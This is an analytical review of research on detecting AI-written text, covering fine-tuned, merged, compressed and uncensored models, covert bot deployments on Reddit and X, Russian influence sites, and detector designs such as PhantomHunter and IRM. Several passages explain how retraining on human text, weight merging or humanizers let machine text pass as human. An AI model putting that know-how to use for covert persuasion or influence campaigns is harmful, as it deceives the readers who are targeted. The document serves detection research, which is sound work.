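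A probe for human versus AI text was right 83% of the time after the second layer and 100% of the time by layer 24, although the test set had only about 100 texts. The early success didn't surprise the researchers, because simple word counts already do fairly well at this task. They were surprised, however, that AI texts also clustered by the company or model family they came from, even though the detector hadn't been given labels showing which model wrote each text. Another probe identified the right family out of six for 91% of texts, compared with 17% for guessing.

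The clusters suggest that Pangram has learned several recognisable styles as well as a general difference between human and AI writing. But the clusters aren't essential for detection, since version 3.2 told human from AI text better than 3.1 did, even though its clusters were fainter.

The list of generators is more informative about modified models than the clusters are. It includes models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as Llama 3.1 and Qwen, but no base models and no versions that a user had retrained. Because the texts came from held-out parts of the detector's training data, the list also gives some indication of which models that data covered. Without base models in the sample, the study can't separate a general sign of machine writing from a sign of assistant training. It would be easy to add text from a Llama 3.1 model retrained on forum posts and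 see whether it falls among the Llama texts or the human ones.

### Newer versions of the commercial detectors

Xu and colleagues published their results in the same month that Pangram 3.3 came out, so they probably tested an earlier version. In its notes for 3.3, the company doesn't describe any of its own test sets as text from base or retrained models, so RAID is the only test set known to include such text.

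Pangram 4 followed in July. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) claims better performance on text unlike the training data, a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%. It also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which must come from a harder test, because the two error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.996. The Decoder (2026) reports that the new version catches 98.8% of text run through 13 common "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to disguise it, and that Pangram 3 was to stay available only until 30 September.

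Neither claim settles whether Pangram 4 recognises the output of base models. A humanizer rewrites an assistant's text, and the company can buy access to humanizers and train on what they produce. There seems to be no published test of Pangram 4 on base models or on models that users have retrained, so it is unclear whether the results from Xu and colleagues are out of date.

An independent test of newer versions covered assistants only. Epoch AI, a research group, ran Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero's model of May 2026 on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", Pangram missed none of the 297 passages and GPTZero missed two. When the prompt contained five passages by a particular author and asked for a piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% and GPTZero 11%. (Epoch AI counted a verdict of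 "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch lowers these figures to 6% and 9%.)

Most of the misses were in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% and GPTZero 24%. In fiction they missed only 1% and 2%. In 2025, by contrast, both detectors missed nearly all the excerpts written by versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on novels. The detectors and models changed between the two studies, but prompting with an author's work made little difference in the 2025 study too. Fine-tuning on human prose can remove the assistant's habits, which mostly remain when a model is only prompted to imitate an author.

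### Why the starting model matters

If detectors work by recognising assistant style, fine-tuning on human text should reduce detection most for assistant-tuned models. It should have less effect on a base model, while fine-tuning a base model on an assistant's answers should make its text easier to detect.

We can check the last two predictions against Xu and Zubiaga's experiment because all its models descend from the same base model, Llama 7B. One pair of models was trained to follow general requests. Its training answers came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and its second stage used preferences from other language models. The other pair was trained to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content. People wrote the training answers for this pair, and users' votes supplied the preferences. The table gives AUROC.

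| Task and detector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| General requests, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Stack Exchange, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Stack Exchange, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Training on another model's answers made Llama easier to detect at both stages and with both detectors. Some of the increase is due to length, since the fine-tuned model's answers were about three times as long as the base model's, and both detectors did better on longer text. The human texts were biomedical answers, which are a poor match for answers to general requests. This mismatch makes the absolute figures unreliable, but it can't easily explain the increase, because all three versions were compared with the same kind of human text.

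The Stack Exchange results have no clear direction. Fine-tuning on people's answers left Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC almost unchanged and raised GPTZero's. Preference training then lowered both. With only 100 human and 100 machine texts per test, each figure could be off by 0.04 to 0.08 by chance, so only GPTZero's changes are large enough to deserve much attention. Xu and Zubiaga conclude that preference training makes text more detectable, but their table supports this only when the preferences came from language models. Detection got slightly worse when they came from people's votes, so the source of the preferences may matter as much as the training method.

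McGovern and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on human text. They fine-tuned Llama 7B, Llama 13B and Falcon-7B on essays by American school students, then applied direct preference optimisation to try to remove the models' recognisable habits. After much adjusting and retraining, they saw no consistent drop in the performance of three detectors: their own classifier, one trained on MAGE, and DetectGPT. They call the experiment inconclusive.

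These results appear to conflict with those for tweets and novels, where a small amount of human text was enough to defeat GPTZero, mostly because the starting models differed. Llama 7B, Llama 13B and Falcon-7B are all base models, with no assistant style for the essays to remove, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models trained on tweets were already assistants. Pagan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could backfire on base models in particular. Other differences may have contributed, including the age of the models and the McGovern group's use of its own classifier, which was built from similar data. The effect of the starting model is bad news for detection, because a user who wants a model that takes requests will normally start from an assistant.

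Users often fine-tune a finished assistant on answers from a stronger one, but none of these experiments tests this directly. The model should pick up the stronger assistant's habits, which commercial detectors have probably seen, so their recall should not fall much. The closest evidence is DeepSeek's retrained Llama, whose text was not especially hard for Xia and colleagues' classifiers. Xu and Zubiaga started with a base model, so their experiment can show only that training on such answers gives a model assistant habits.

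### Merged and compressed models

The studies by Xu and colleagues, McGovern and colleagues, and Xu and Zubiaga did not test detectors on merged or compressed models, so the expected effect of merging or compression on detection has to be inferred.

With compression there is a useful limit, because a detector's recall on two models can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between them:

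$$|\text{recall on the compressed model} - \text{recall on its parent}| \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{parent},\ \text{compressed}).$$

If a detector catches 95% of the parent model's text and the total variation distance (TV) between the two versions is 0.03, it must catch at least 92% of the compressed version's text. The same limit applies to intrinsic detectability because, by the triangle inequality, compression can bring the model's text closer to human writing by at most the TV between the two versions.

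This guarantee weakens for long texts, where TV can be large, so the argument then depends on whether quantization makes the output more like human writing. Quantization rounds parameters to nearby values, which has no inherent tendency to do that. Severe rounding could flatten a model's predictions and make its word choices a little more surprising, which might lead a likelihood-based detector to classify the text as human. Trained classifiers should be barely affected, since a 4-bit assistant keeps habits such as giving unrequested advice.

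Merging depends on the ingredients. Let $W$ be the original assistant's parameters and $\Delta$ the change that fine-tuning made to them. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W+\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}W = W + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta,$$

which is the original model with half the correction. If $\Delta$ came from forum posts, the merged model should be easier to detect than the gardener's and harder than the original. It needn't fall halfway, because a model's prose doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. In the tweet experiment, fine-tuning on 800 tweets did nearly as much damage to detection as fine-tuning on 2,000, so half a correction could turn out to be most of the way.

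Averaging the weights of two assistants built on the same base model should produce another assistant, which detectors should mostly still catch. Averaging an assistant with its own base model is more likely to produce a model that evades them. This requires no training text and halves what the company's later training added, including the habits that led GPTZero and Pangram to score the two versions of Llama so differently.

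## Modified models observed in real use

In the experiments so far, researchers retrained the models themselves and knew which texts came from them. In real use, someone else builds the model, and an investigator has to work out afterwards whether a machine wrote the text.

### A forum of 108 retrained bots

The first large collection of text from modified models in real use came from r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a Reddit forum where every user is a bot. Its moderators fine-tuned 108 copies of OpenAI's GPT-2, each on 500,000 posts and comments from a different Reddit forum, such as r/conspiracy or r/wallstreetbets. The bots then replied to one another. *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild* (Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq, 2021) gathered the 401,214 comments that the bots posted between June 2019 and January 2020.

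Each bot had learned much from its forum. The bots wrote longer comments where people did, with correlations above 0.83 across the 108 pairs. But the bots' vocabularies overlapped more than those of the human forums, probably because all the bots shared GPT-2's pretraining. Their comments were also harder to read, averaging 16.8 on a scale that roughly corresponds to years of schooling, compared with 11.5 for people's comments.

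Diwan and colleagues tried to identify which bot wrote each comment. They trained classifiers on 800 comments from each bot and tested them on 200 more. The best one was a retrained RoBERTa model with a small neural network on top. Its precision (how often it was right when it named a given bot) averaged 46.0% across the bots. It attributed 43.6% of the comments to the right bot, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The right bot was among its top ten guesses 69.7% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

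When the classifier could decline to answer, its precision rose to 87%, but the share of comments it correctly attributed fell to 27%. With only ten bots to choose from, precision was 63%.

These figures measure how well the source of a text was identified, not how often machine text was detected. The two tasks require different evidence. If one bot learned from gardeners and another from poker players, the word "compost" would help tell their comments apart, but it wouldn't help distinguish the gardening bot from a gardener. A habit that all bots share would show that a bot wrote the comment, but not which one.

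The retrained RoBERTa grouped comments largely by topic, with r/wallstreetbets standing out and r/science close to r/askscience. Earlier researchers had used word probabilities to separate GPT-2's text from people's with an AUROC of 0.87, but these probabilities were nearly useless for identifying which bot wrote a comment, with a precision below 8%. Diwan and colleagues suggest that pretraining shapes these probabilities more than fine-tuning does.

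If that is right, it is mildly good news for detection, because the bots still had something in common after 108 different retrainings. But GPT-2 was a base model, so these bots had no assistant style for retraining to remove.

The method also needs sample text from every candidate, so it couldn't identify the gardener's model. The classifier can only choose among bots, so it would attribute a human comment from r/wallstreetbets to one of them, probably the r/wallstreetbets bot.

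### Twitter bots that declared themselves

An older collection, *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020), does address whether a human or a machine wrote a text. It contains 25,572 tweets, half from 23 bots and half from the 17 real people they imitated. The bots' makers had often trained them on those people's tweets.

The researchers trained 13 detectors on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 90%, and a RoBERTa classifier did best. All 13 had trouble with the GPT-2 bots, which wrote only about 29% of the machine tweets. Many of the other bots used much cruder methods, such as Markov chains, which choose each word by how often it followed the previous one in the training text. Even in 2020, the newest kind of generator was the hardest to detect, so the overall accuracy overstates how well the detectors worked on it.

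Fagni and colleagues found the bots by searching the web, GitHub and Twitter for accounts that mentioned automated text generation in their profiles or code. This search could not have found undisclosed bots. Everyone also knew that the users on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 were bots. So neither collection can show how often people or detectors notice a retrained model when someone passes off its text as human writing.

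### A fine-tuned GPT-4o among unsuspecting users

The closest documented match to the gardener's model is a version of GPT-4o that University of Zurich researchers used on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers took part through covert accounts from November 2024 to March 2025.

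In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply, according to the abstract. Unmodified GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the first two kinds, one with personal details about the poster and one without. For the third, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on past comments that had earned a delta, to match the community's style. Each time, the software drafted 16 replies, another language model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

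The fine-tuned model's comments earned a delta 9% of the time, compared with 17% and 18% for the unmodified models and 3% for people. Fine-tuning on the forum's most successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive, perhaps because it made them more like what people there normally write.

The researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is their own account, and it covers the unmodified models too, so forum users may just not have been looking for bots. The abstract reports no detector test.

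The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments. The moderators called the experiment unauthorized, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

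The later analysis covers 1,532 comments. If the records list which model wrote each one, anyone could run GPTZero and Pangram on them and compare the results across the three groups. This would be a rare test of detectors on a retrained model in real use where the source of each comment is known.

### Influence campaigns with uncensored models

Political campaigns have used a different kind of modified model, the "uncensored" model, which is an open-weight assistant retrained or edited to stop refusing requests. The changes are meant to affect what the model will write about, not how it writes.

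*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 accounts on X that posted more than 130,000 replies, mostly supporting Republican candidates in the 2024 US elections. The network also posted about sport, probably as camouflage. Its operators first used an OpenAI model, then switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a line of uncensored models by the developer Eric Hartford.

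Linvill and Warren could identify both models because the posts contained text that the operators had failed to remove. In May 2024 one account told a US senator that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". Later replies ended with notes such as "This response is in compliance with the user's request". Some mentioned saving kittens, which makes sense only given the instructions Hartford had published for Dolphin. The instructions say that the model will receive a $2,000 tip each time it obeys and that a kitten will die each time it refuses.

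Linvill and Warren don't mention using a detector. They found no sign that X had suspended any of the network's accounts, and they ask how many similar networks remain undiscovered.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is larger. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites that its operators set up that year. The security company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely created them with support from Russian military intelligence. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* says that a Moscow organisation built its own server for generative AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its activity, and that Russian military intelligence helped pay for the server. Recorded Future links Dougan to the same organisation.

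Several clues suggest the server runs an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3. One article contained a chatbot's remark about its "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". A site linked to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with privately hosted models. In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine. He had also spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama.

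Recorded Future could only guess which exact model was used. It names two candidates, one of them a Dolphin model, largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions of a Llama model with roughly the right cutoff date. As with the network on X, the report mentions no text detector. The company traced the sites through shared servers and registration records, and recognised the AI writing from leftovers in the articles.

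A detector would probably have caught most of these articles, although neither report includes a test, because the model evidently still wrote like an assistant after losing its refusals and the articles are much longer than tweets. Another leftover on a CopyCop site reads, "As an AI chatbot, I aim to provide helpful and accurate responses". Dougan has also said that he asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune on. Text from a model trained on those articles would be harder to detect, because human journalists presumably wrote most of them. Recorded Future doesn't report whether TASS agreed.

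Recorded Future also points out that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which leads to more of these slips. Uncensored models may therefore be over-represented among the known cases. A model fine-tuned only to write forum posts is less likely to produce a chatbot's apology, so investigators have less to find.

Investigators relied on the same sort of mistake before uncensored models became common. *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* reports that in mid-2023 a team including Menczer found more than a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter. The team could find them because the bots' makers had let a few telltale posts through. In the copy published by the radio station AM 920 The Answer, Menczer adds that even AI models trained to detect AI-generated content failed. He doesn't describe the bots' language model as modified, so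 retraining may have had nothing to do with that failure.

### Fraud

Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that criminals are increasingly using uncensored models, such as Llama 2 Uncensored, which anyone can run at home through Ollama. One seller advertised a model called OnionGPT on a hacking forum.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied uncensored models that power criminal services and described how hard it is to find them among the huge number of models on Hugging Face. They searched for the models rather than the texts produced with them. Scam emails don't come labeled with the model used, so this research can't show how much fraudulent text comes from modified models or how much of it a detector would flag.

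### What surveys of AI text can't count

Researchers often estimate how much text is AI-written by running a detector on a large sample. If the detector misses text from retrained models, that text is counted as human-written, and researchers can't see the error from the results.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, used this method on the web pages that AI search engines cite. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and extracted the text of 19,154 of the cited pages. Pangram classed about 16% as AI-written. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%) and lowest for ChatGPT (7.3%).

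In a test before the audit, Pangram and GPTZero each correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, all three models were unmodified assistants.

In a second, much less reassuring check, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-generated "slop". Pangram labeled 33 of them as human-written and GPTZero labeled 32. If AI wrote all the articles, Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero missed 30%.

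The number of disagreements shows that both detectors passed the same 23 articles. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared only about ten, so something about these articles made them look human to both. Nobody verified each article's origin, so people may have written or heavily edited them. The sites may also have used a model without the usual assistant style. The check can't separate these explanations, but it shows that adding a second detector may not help much, because both may miss the same articles.

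Allaham and Diakopoulos call their 16% a lower bound, which is reasonable as long as false positives are rare. If Pangram also missed 31% of the AI-written pages in the audit, the true figure would be about 23%. They say they chose Pangram over GPTZero because it missed slightly more AI text and so gave a more conservative estimate. This is an odd reason, since missing more AI text makes a lower bound less informative without making it safer.

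*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used two detectors to examine 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. The researchers calibrated one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, on GPT-4o because that was the only model whose comments it could reliably recognise. By this measure, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. The second detector found no clear change.

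Those counts could easily leave out comments from a retrained model. That would matter less than in an estimate of the total, because the survey compares two groups of communities, and the comparison would be skewed only if the missed comments grew faster in one group than in the other.

### A worked example of undercounting

Let $m$ be the share of texts that are machine-written and $s$ the share of those that come from models retrained on human writing. Let $r_u$ be the detector's recall on unmodified models and $r_m$ its recall on the retrained ones. If the detector never flags human text, the survey reports

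$$R = m\,[(1-s)\,r_u + s\,r_m].$$

Suppose that 30% of texts are machine-written and that a fifth of those come from retrained models. For recall, take 97% and 3%, Pangram's results on unmodified models and on GPT-4o fine-tuned on novels. Then

$$R = 0.30 \times (0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.03) = 0.235.$$

The survey reports 23.5% instead of 30%. The one-fifth share is an assumption chosen for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

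| Assumed share from retrained models | Survey reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 15.0% |

The uncertainty in the 3% recall matters less, because raising the recall to 17%, the top of its plausible range, brings the survey's figure only to 24.3%.

Researchers sometimes correct a survey by dividing its result by the detector's known recall. Using the 97% recall measured on unmodified models raises the estimate from 23.5% to 24.2%, still well short of 30%. The survey would give the same result if 24.2% of texts were machine-written and nobody used retrained models.

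Trends can also mislead. Suppose machine-written text grows from 30% to 36% of the total, while the share of machine-written text that comes from retrained models doubles from 20% to 40%. The survey's figure falls from 23.5% to 21.4%, and a reader would conclude that AI writing was declining.

Researchers can't replace the assumed one-fifth share without knowing how much text retrained models produce and where it ends up. The number of derivatives on Hugging Face doesn't show this, because one heavily used model can produce more text than thousands of rarely used ones. Text from uncensored assistants shouldn't count towards the share if detectors still catch it.

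OpenAI and Microsoft could report how much text their customers' fine-tuned models generate, which would cover some of the use of modified closed models. No such records exist for models run on private computers. Researchers could instead draw a random sample of published texts and ask their authors, in confidence, whether they used AI and which model. Some would lie or not reply, but the answers wouldn't depend on what a detector can recognise. Researchers could also run detectors on the same texts to measure recall directly instead of relying on borrowed figures.

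## Detectors built to recognise families of modified models

A detector builder can't obtain the gardener's model, but can download its parent, retrain copies of it on several other collections of human text, and train a detector on the copies' output. If every retrained version keeps some of the parent's traits, the detector might recognise a version that wasn't used in its training. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomHunter*, built a detector on this idea and tested it on models they had kept out of its training.

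They first measured the problem by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on abstracts of scientific papers and saving copies along the way. The more abstracts the model was trained on, the worse two existing detectors did on its text. After 11.3 million tokens, the accuracy of SeqXGPT, a classifier that takes word probabilities as input, had fallen by 41%.

Shi and colleagues next compared twelve models: the assistant versions of Llama 2 7B, Google's Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, plus three fine-tuned descendants of each. Related models mostly assigned similar probabilities to the tokens of a text, which they call a family trait. The unmodified Gemma, however, was closer to all four Mistral models (similarities of 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is identical) than to its own descendants (0.85 to 0.89), while those descendants were very close to one another (0.97 to 0.99). So models fine-tuned from the same parent can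 resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, as the classifiers trained on tweets also suggested.

### How PhantomHunter works

PhantomHunter runs a text through the three unmodified parent models and records the probability each one gives to every token. A text of 200 tokens becomes three lists of 200 numbers. The rest of the detector uses only these lists. A small neural network condenses each list into 128 numbers.

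Training then pursues three aims at once. The first is to give texts from the same family similar numbers and texts from different families dissimilar ones, a technique called contrastive learning. The second is to predict which family a text came from. The third is to tell human from machine text, using one small classifier, or "expert", per family. The final score is

$$P(\text{machine}) = \sum_k w_k\, e_k,$$

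where $w_k$ is the predicted probability that the text belongs to family $k$, and $e_k$ is that family's expert's estimate that a machine wrote it. If the family probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the experts' estimates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.78, and PhantomHunter flags the text because it is above 0.5.

### Results on held-out versions

Shi and colleagues retrained each parent model on human-written abstracts in computer science, physics or a mixture of other subjects. They also retrained each parent on human answers to questions about finance, medicine and general topics. They made one set of models with full fine-tuning and another with LoRA.

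PhantomHunter learned from the parent models and from versions retrained on physics and the other sciences, or on medicine and general questions. The versions retrained on computer science and finance appeared only in the test.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for machine text and human text. DeTeCtive is a trained classifier that treats each model as an author with its own style.

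| Detector | Abstracts, full | Abstracts, LoRA | Answers, full | Answers, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomHunter | 96.2 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| DeTeCtive | 84.4 | 92.6 | 94.2 | 90.9 |
| SeqXGPT | 92.9 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 86.8 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 82.8 | 79.7 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 66.7 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 88.7 |

PhantomHunter came first every time, by two to six points over the next best. Its LoRA results on abstracts are less impressive, because Fast-DetectGPT did nearly as well using GPT-Neo-2.7B, an old scoring model unrelated to any of the three families. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but Shi and colleagues used the same low rate for both, so the LoRA models may have changed little. On the harder test, full fine-tuning on millions of tokens of abstracts, PhantomHunter beat Fast-DetectGPT by almost 30 points.

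Most of the detector's success came from the probability lists. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with features from a RoBERTa model, macro F1 on models fully fine-tuned on abstracts fell from 96 to 81. Removing the contrastive step lowered the score by three points, and removing the experts lowered it by six.

PhantomHunter's F1 scores make its errors on human abstracts hard to see. The abstract test had 5,618 machine texts and only 208 human ones, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 98 for the machine class. PhantomHunter's two F1 scores and these totals imply that it flagged 16 of the 208 human abstracts in the test with fully fine-tuned models and 20 in the test with LoRA models, a false-positive rate of 8% to 10%. In the test on answers from the LoRA models, the scores imply that it flagged no human answers but missed 44 of 612 machine answers.

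A better threshold would remove much of this error. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PhantomHunter caught 99.5% of the machine texts, while four commercial detectors caught between 33% (Winston AI) and 70% (HasteWire). The four did not include GPTZero or Pangram. The 99.5% figure is rough because the test had only a few hundred human texts, so a 1% limit allows only a few false alarms.

PhantomHunter was much worse at naming a model's family than at detecting generated text. Its F1 score for naming the family ranged from 98 for the Gemma model fully fine-tuned on abstracts to 48 for the Llama model fine-tuned on finance text with LoRA. Shi and colleagues conclude that even a rough sense of family helps detection. But detection may instead rely mostly on something all three families share, in which case "family-aware" slightly overstates how much the method depends on family.

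Model families leave traces in their text, at least when nobody has retrained the models to sound human. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that picked the right one of eight models from different families 81% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. With two Llama models, it was right only 61% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They report that even LoRA versions trained on mathematics problems can still be distinguished from their parent. The study tested attribution (which model wrote a text) rather than detection (whether a model wrote it), but the similarity between related models is what a family detector needs.

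The biggest gap in the tests is their coverage of other model families. Shi and colleagues tested no models from the Qwen family, now the most popular starting point for modified models, and say that performance on that family is unknown. Covering each new family would require retraining its parent model a few times and running one more model on every text.

### Why tweets were so much harder

PhantomHunter's results seem to conflict with those of Dawkins and colleagues, whose classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on tweets when trained on a sister model's output. But the experiments differed in several ways.

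| | Tweets | PhantomHunter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | about 25 words | about 235 tokens per abstract |
| Kind of writing | casual posts on contentious topics | abstracts and factual answers |
| Data used to retrain the hidden model | 800 or 2,000 tweets | 6.4 million tokens of abstracts or 235,000 of answers |
| Data used to retrain its sisters | the same pool of tweets | other subjects |
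| Models the detector learned from | one | nine |
| Parent known | yes | yes |

Two of these differences can't explain the conflicting results, because they should have made PhantomHunter's task harder. Its hidden models had been retrained far more, and their sister models had been trained on different subjects. Knowing the parent model can't explain the conflict either, since both experiments had that advantage.

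Length probably explains the most. An abstract is roughly seven times as long as a tweet. If it carries seven times as much independent evidence and the scores follow bell curves, a classifier that is right 72% of the time on tweets would be right

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{7}\times\Phi^{-1}(0.72)\right) \approx 94\%$$

of the time on abstracts. Sentences in one abstract aren't independent, so the real gain from length should be smaller. Dawkins and colleagues themselves expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit.

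PhantomHunter's design explains only a small part of the gap between 72% and 96% accuracy. The same test included a RoBERTa classifier, the kind of detector that Dawkins and colleagues used. On the fully fine-tuned abstract models, its F1 scores imply that it missed 2% of machine texts and flagged 16% of human ones, which would be about 91% accuracy on balanced data. PhantomHunter's equivalent figure is 96%. Most of the gap therefore comes from longer texts, more training models and perhaps an easier kind of writing. Abstracts are formal and tidy, so an assistant's usual style has to change less to produce them.

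Dawkins and colleagues offer their half-million generated tweets to other researchers, so someone could test PhantomHunter on those from fine-tuned Llama models, which would settle much of the question. Until then, PhantomHunter's results give reason to expect some success on the gardener's longer posts and very little on one-line replies.

### Probes that learn from few examples

Other detectors are meant to work on unfamiliar generators in general. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of Llama 3 8B, which reads each text but need not have written it. Each layer represents the last token of the text as 4,096 numbers. They condensed these to 100 per layer and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum, to separate human from machine text. The detector's score is the average over all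 layers.

The probe's weights for a layer define a direction in the space of the model's internal states at that layer, and a text scores high if its internal state lies far along that direction. Probes trained on different collections learned similar directions, which would explain why they transfer well. On RAID, probes trained on text from one generator and tested on text from another had an average AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the generator tested. A fully retrained RoBERTa scored 0.91 to 0.97.

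The probes came close to their best performance after training on 10 to 100 labelled texts, about half of them written by humans, while the RoBERTa classifier needed many more. They also did well on short texts, with an AUROC of 0.96 on English social media posts.

Quaremba and colleagues tested no models that users had retrained. If the shared direction mostly represents assistant style, a probe trained on ChatGPT should classify the gardener's posts as human, much as GPTZero did with the fine-tuned tweets. A new probe trained on 50 of those posts could do better, because it could learn whatever differences remain between them and human writing. It might need more than 50, though, because that figure comes from generators whose text is easy to distinguish, and a weaker signal takes more examples to find.

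### Discarding what is specific to one generator

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, suspect that classifiers rely on quirks of the models whose text they were trained on. Their detector passes each text through BERT, an older language model, and splits the result into two sets of features. It is trained to predict whether a machine wrote the text from one set, and which generator wrote it from the other.

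Training separates the detection features from the generator features in three steps. It first compresses both sets, so that neither has room for information it doesn't need. It then mixes generator features from other texts into the detection features and trains the detector to give the right answer anyway. Finally, it adjusts each set so that it still works for its own task but is useless for the other.

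To test this on MAGE, Pu and colleagues left out one of seven families at a time and trained on the other six. Accuracy on the missing family ranged from 69% for Google's FLAN-T5 to 97% for models by the research group EleutherAI. It averaged 88%, compared with 84% for a plain BERT classifier. This modest gain was largest, at seven to eight points, on two of the families where plain BERT was least accurate.

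In a second experiment, Pu and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 12,000 and varied the number of model families they came from. Going from two families to five raised accuracy on Meta's OPT models from 73% to 83%, and on FLAN-T5 from 55% to 65%. Plain BERT also improved, by five to seven points. This supports the idea that PhantomHunter benefited from being trained on nine models instead of one.

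None of the 20 generators was a user's private version. Unlike PhantomHunter, the method discards the signs of a particular generator, which may be the ones that survive retraining. If the training set contained only assistants, the detector would keep assistant style, the feature they most obviously share, and discard the rest. It should then fail on the gardener's posts. Adding a few dozen models retrained on human text would make assistant style a less reliable clue and lead the detector to use others. Pu and colleagues haven't tried this, but their result on variety is encouraging.

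### Comparing an assistant with its base model

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, propose a likelihood-based detector, IRM, that comes close to measuring assistant style directly. It takes an instruction-tuned model and the base model it came from, and computes

$$r(x) = \sum_i \log\frac{p_{\text{inst}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_{\text{base}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}.$$

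The score is high if assistant training made a text's words more likely. Liu and colleagues derive it from the mathematics of preference tuning, in which the ratio of the text's probability after training to its probability before implicitly measures how well an answer matches the preferences the model learned. The detector needs a threshold but no training of its own.

On text from four assistants in the DetectRL benchmark, IRM had an AUROC of 0.97 using Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version, while Binoculars had 0.92 with the same pair. IRM's AUROC varied greatly with the model pair, dropping to 0.87 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.75 with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Because IRM's score is a sum over tokens, the best threshold changes with the length of the text.

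Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) later tested IRM with the larger Llama 3 8B pair in *Once a Response, Always a Response*. (This is not the Bao of Fast-DetectGPT.) IRM had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on DetectRL and 0.88 on RAID, which includes base models. Over all their benchmarks, IRM caught 73% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and their own variant, EchoPrompt, caught 82%. EchoPrompt adds a sentence before the text to tell the instruction-tuned model that an AI assistant wrote what follows, so it relies even more explicitly on assistant style.

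No modified models appear in either set of tests, but for IRM the prediction follows from the formula. If a generator picks the next token with probabilities $g$, the average contribution of that token to the score is

$$\sum_v g(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{inst}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)} = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) - \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\text{inst}}).$$

The score is positive when the generator is closer to the assistant than to the base model. Base models learn mostly from human-written text, so retraining a generator on human posts should move it towards the base model and lower the score.

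If the base model in the rose example chooses words exactly as gardeners do, and the original model serves as the assistant, the original model's words average +0.23, the gardeners' −0.21 and the retrained model's −0.41. IRM would therefore rate the retrained model's words as more human than the gardeners'. An uncensored model that still writes like an assistant should keep a high score.

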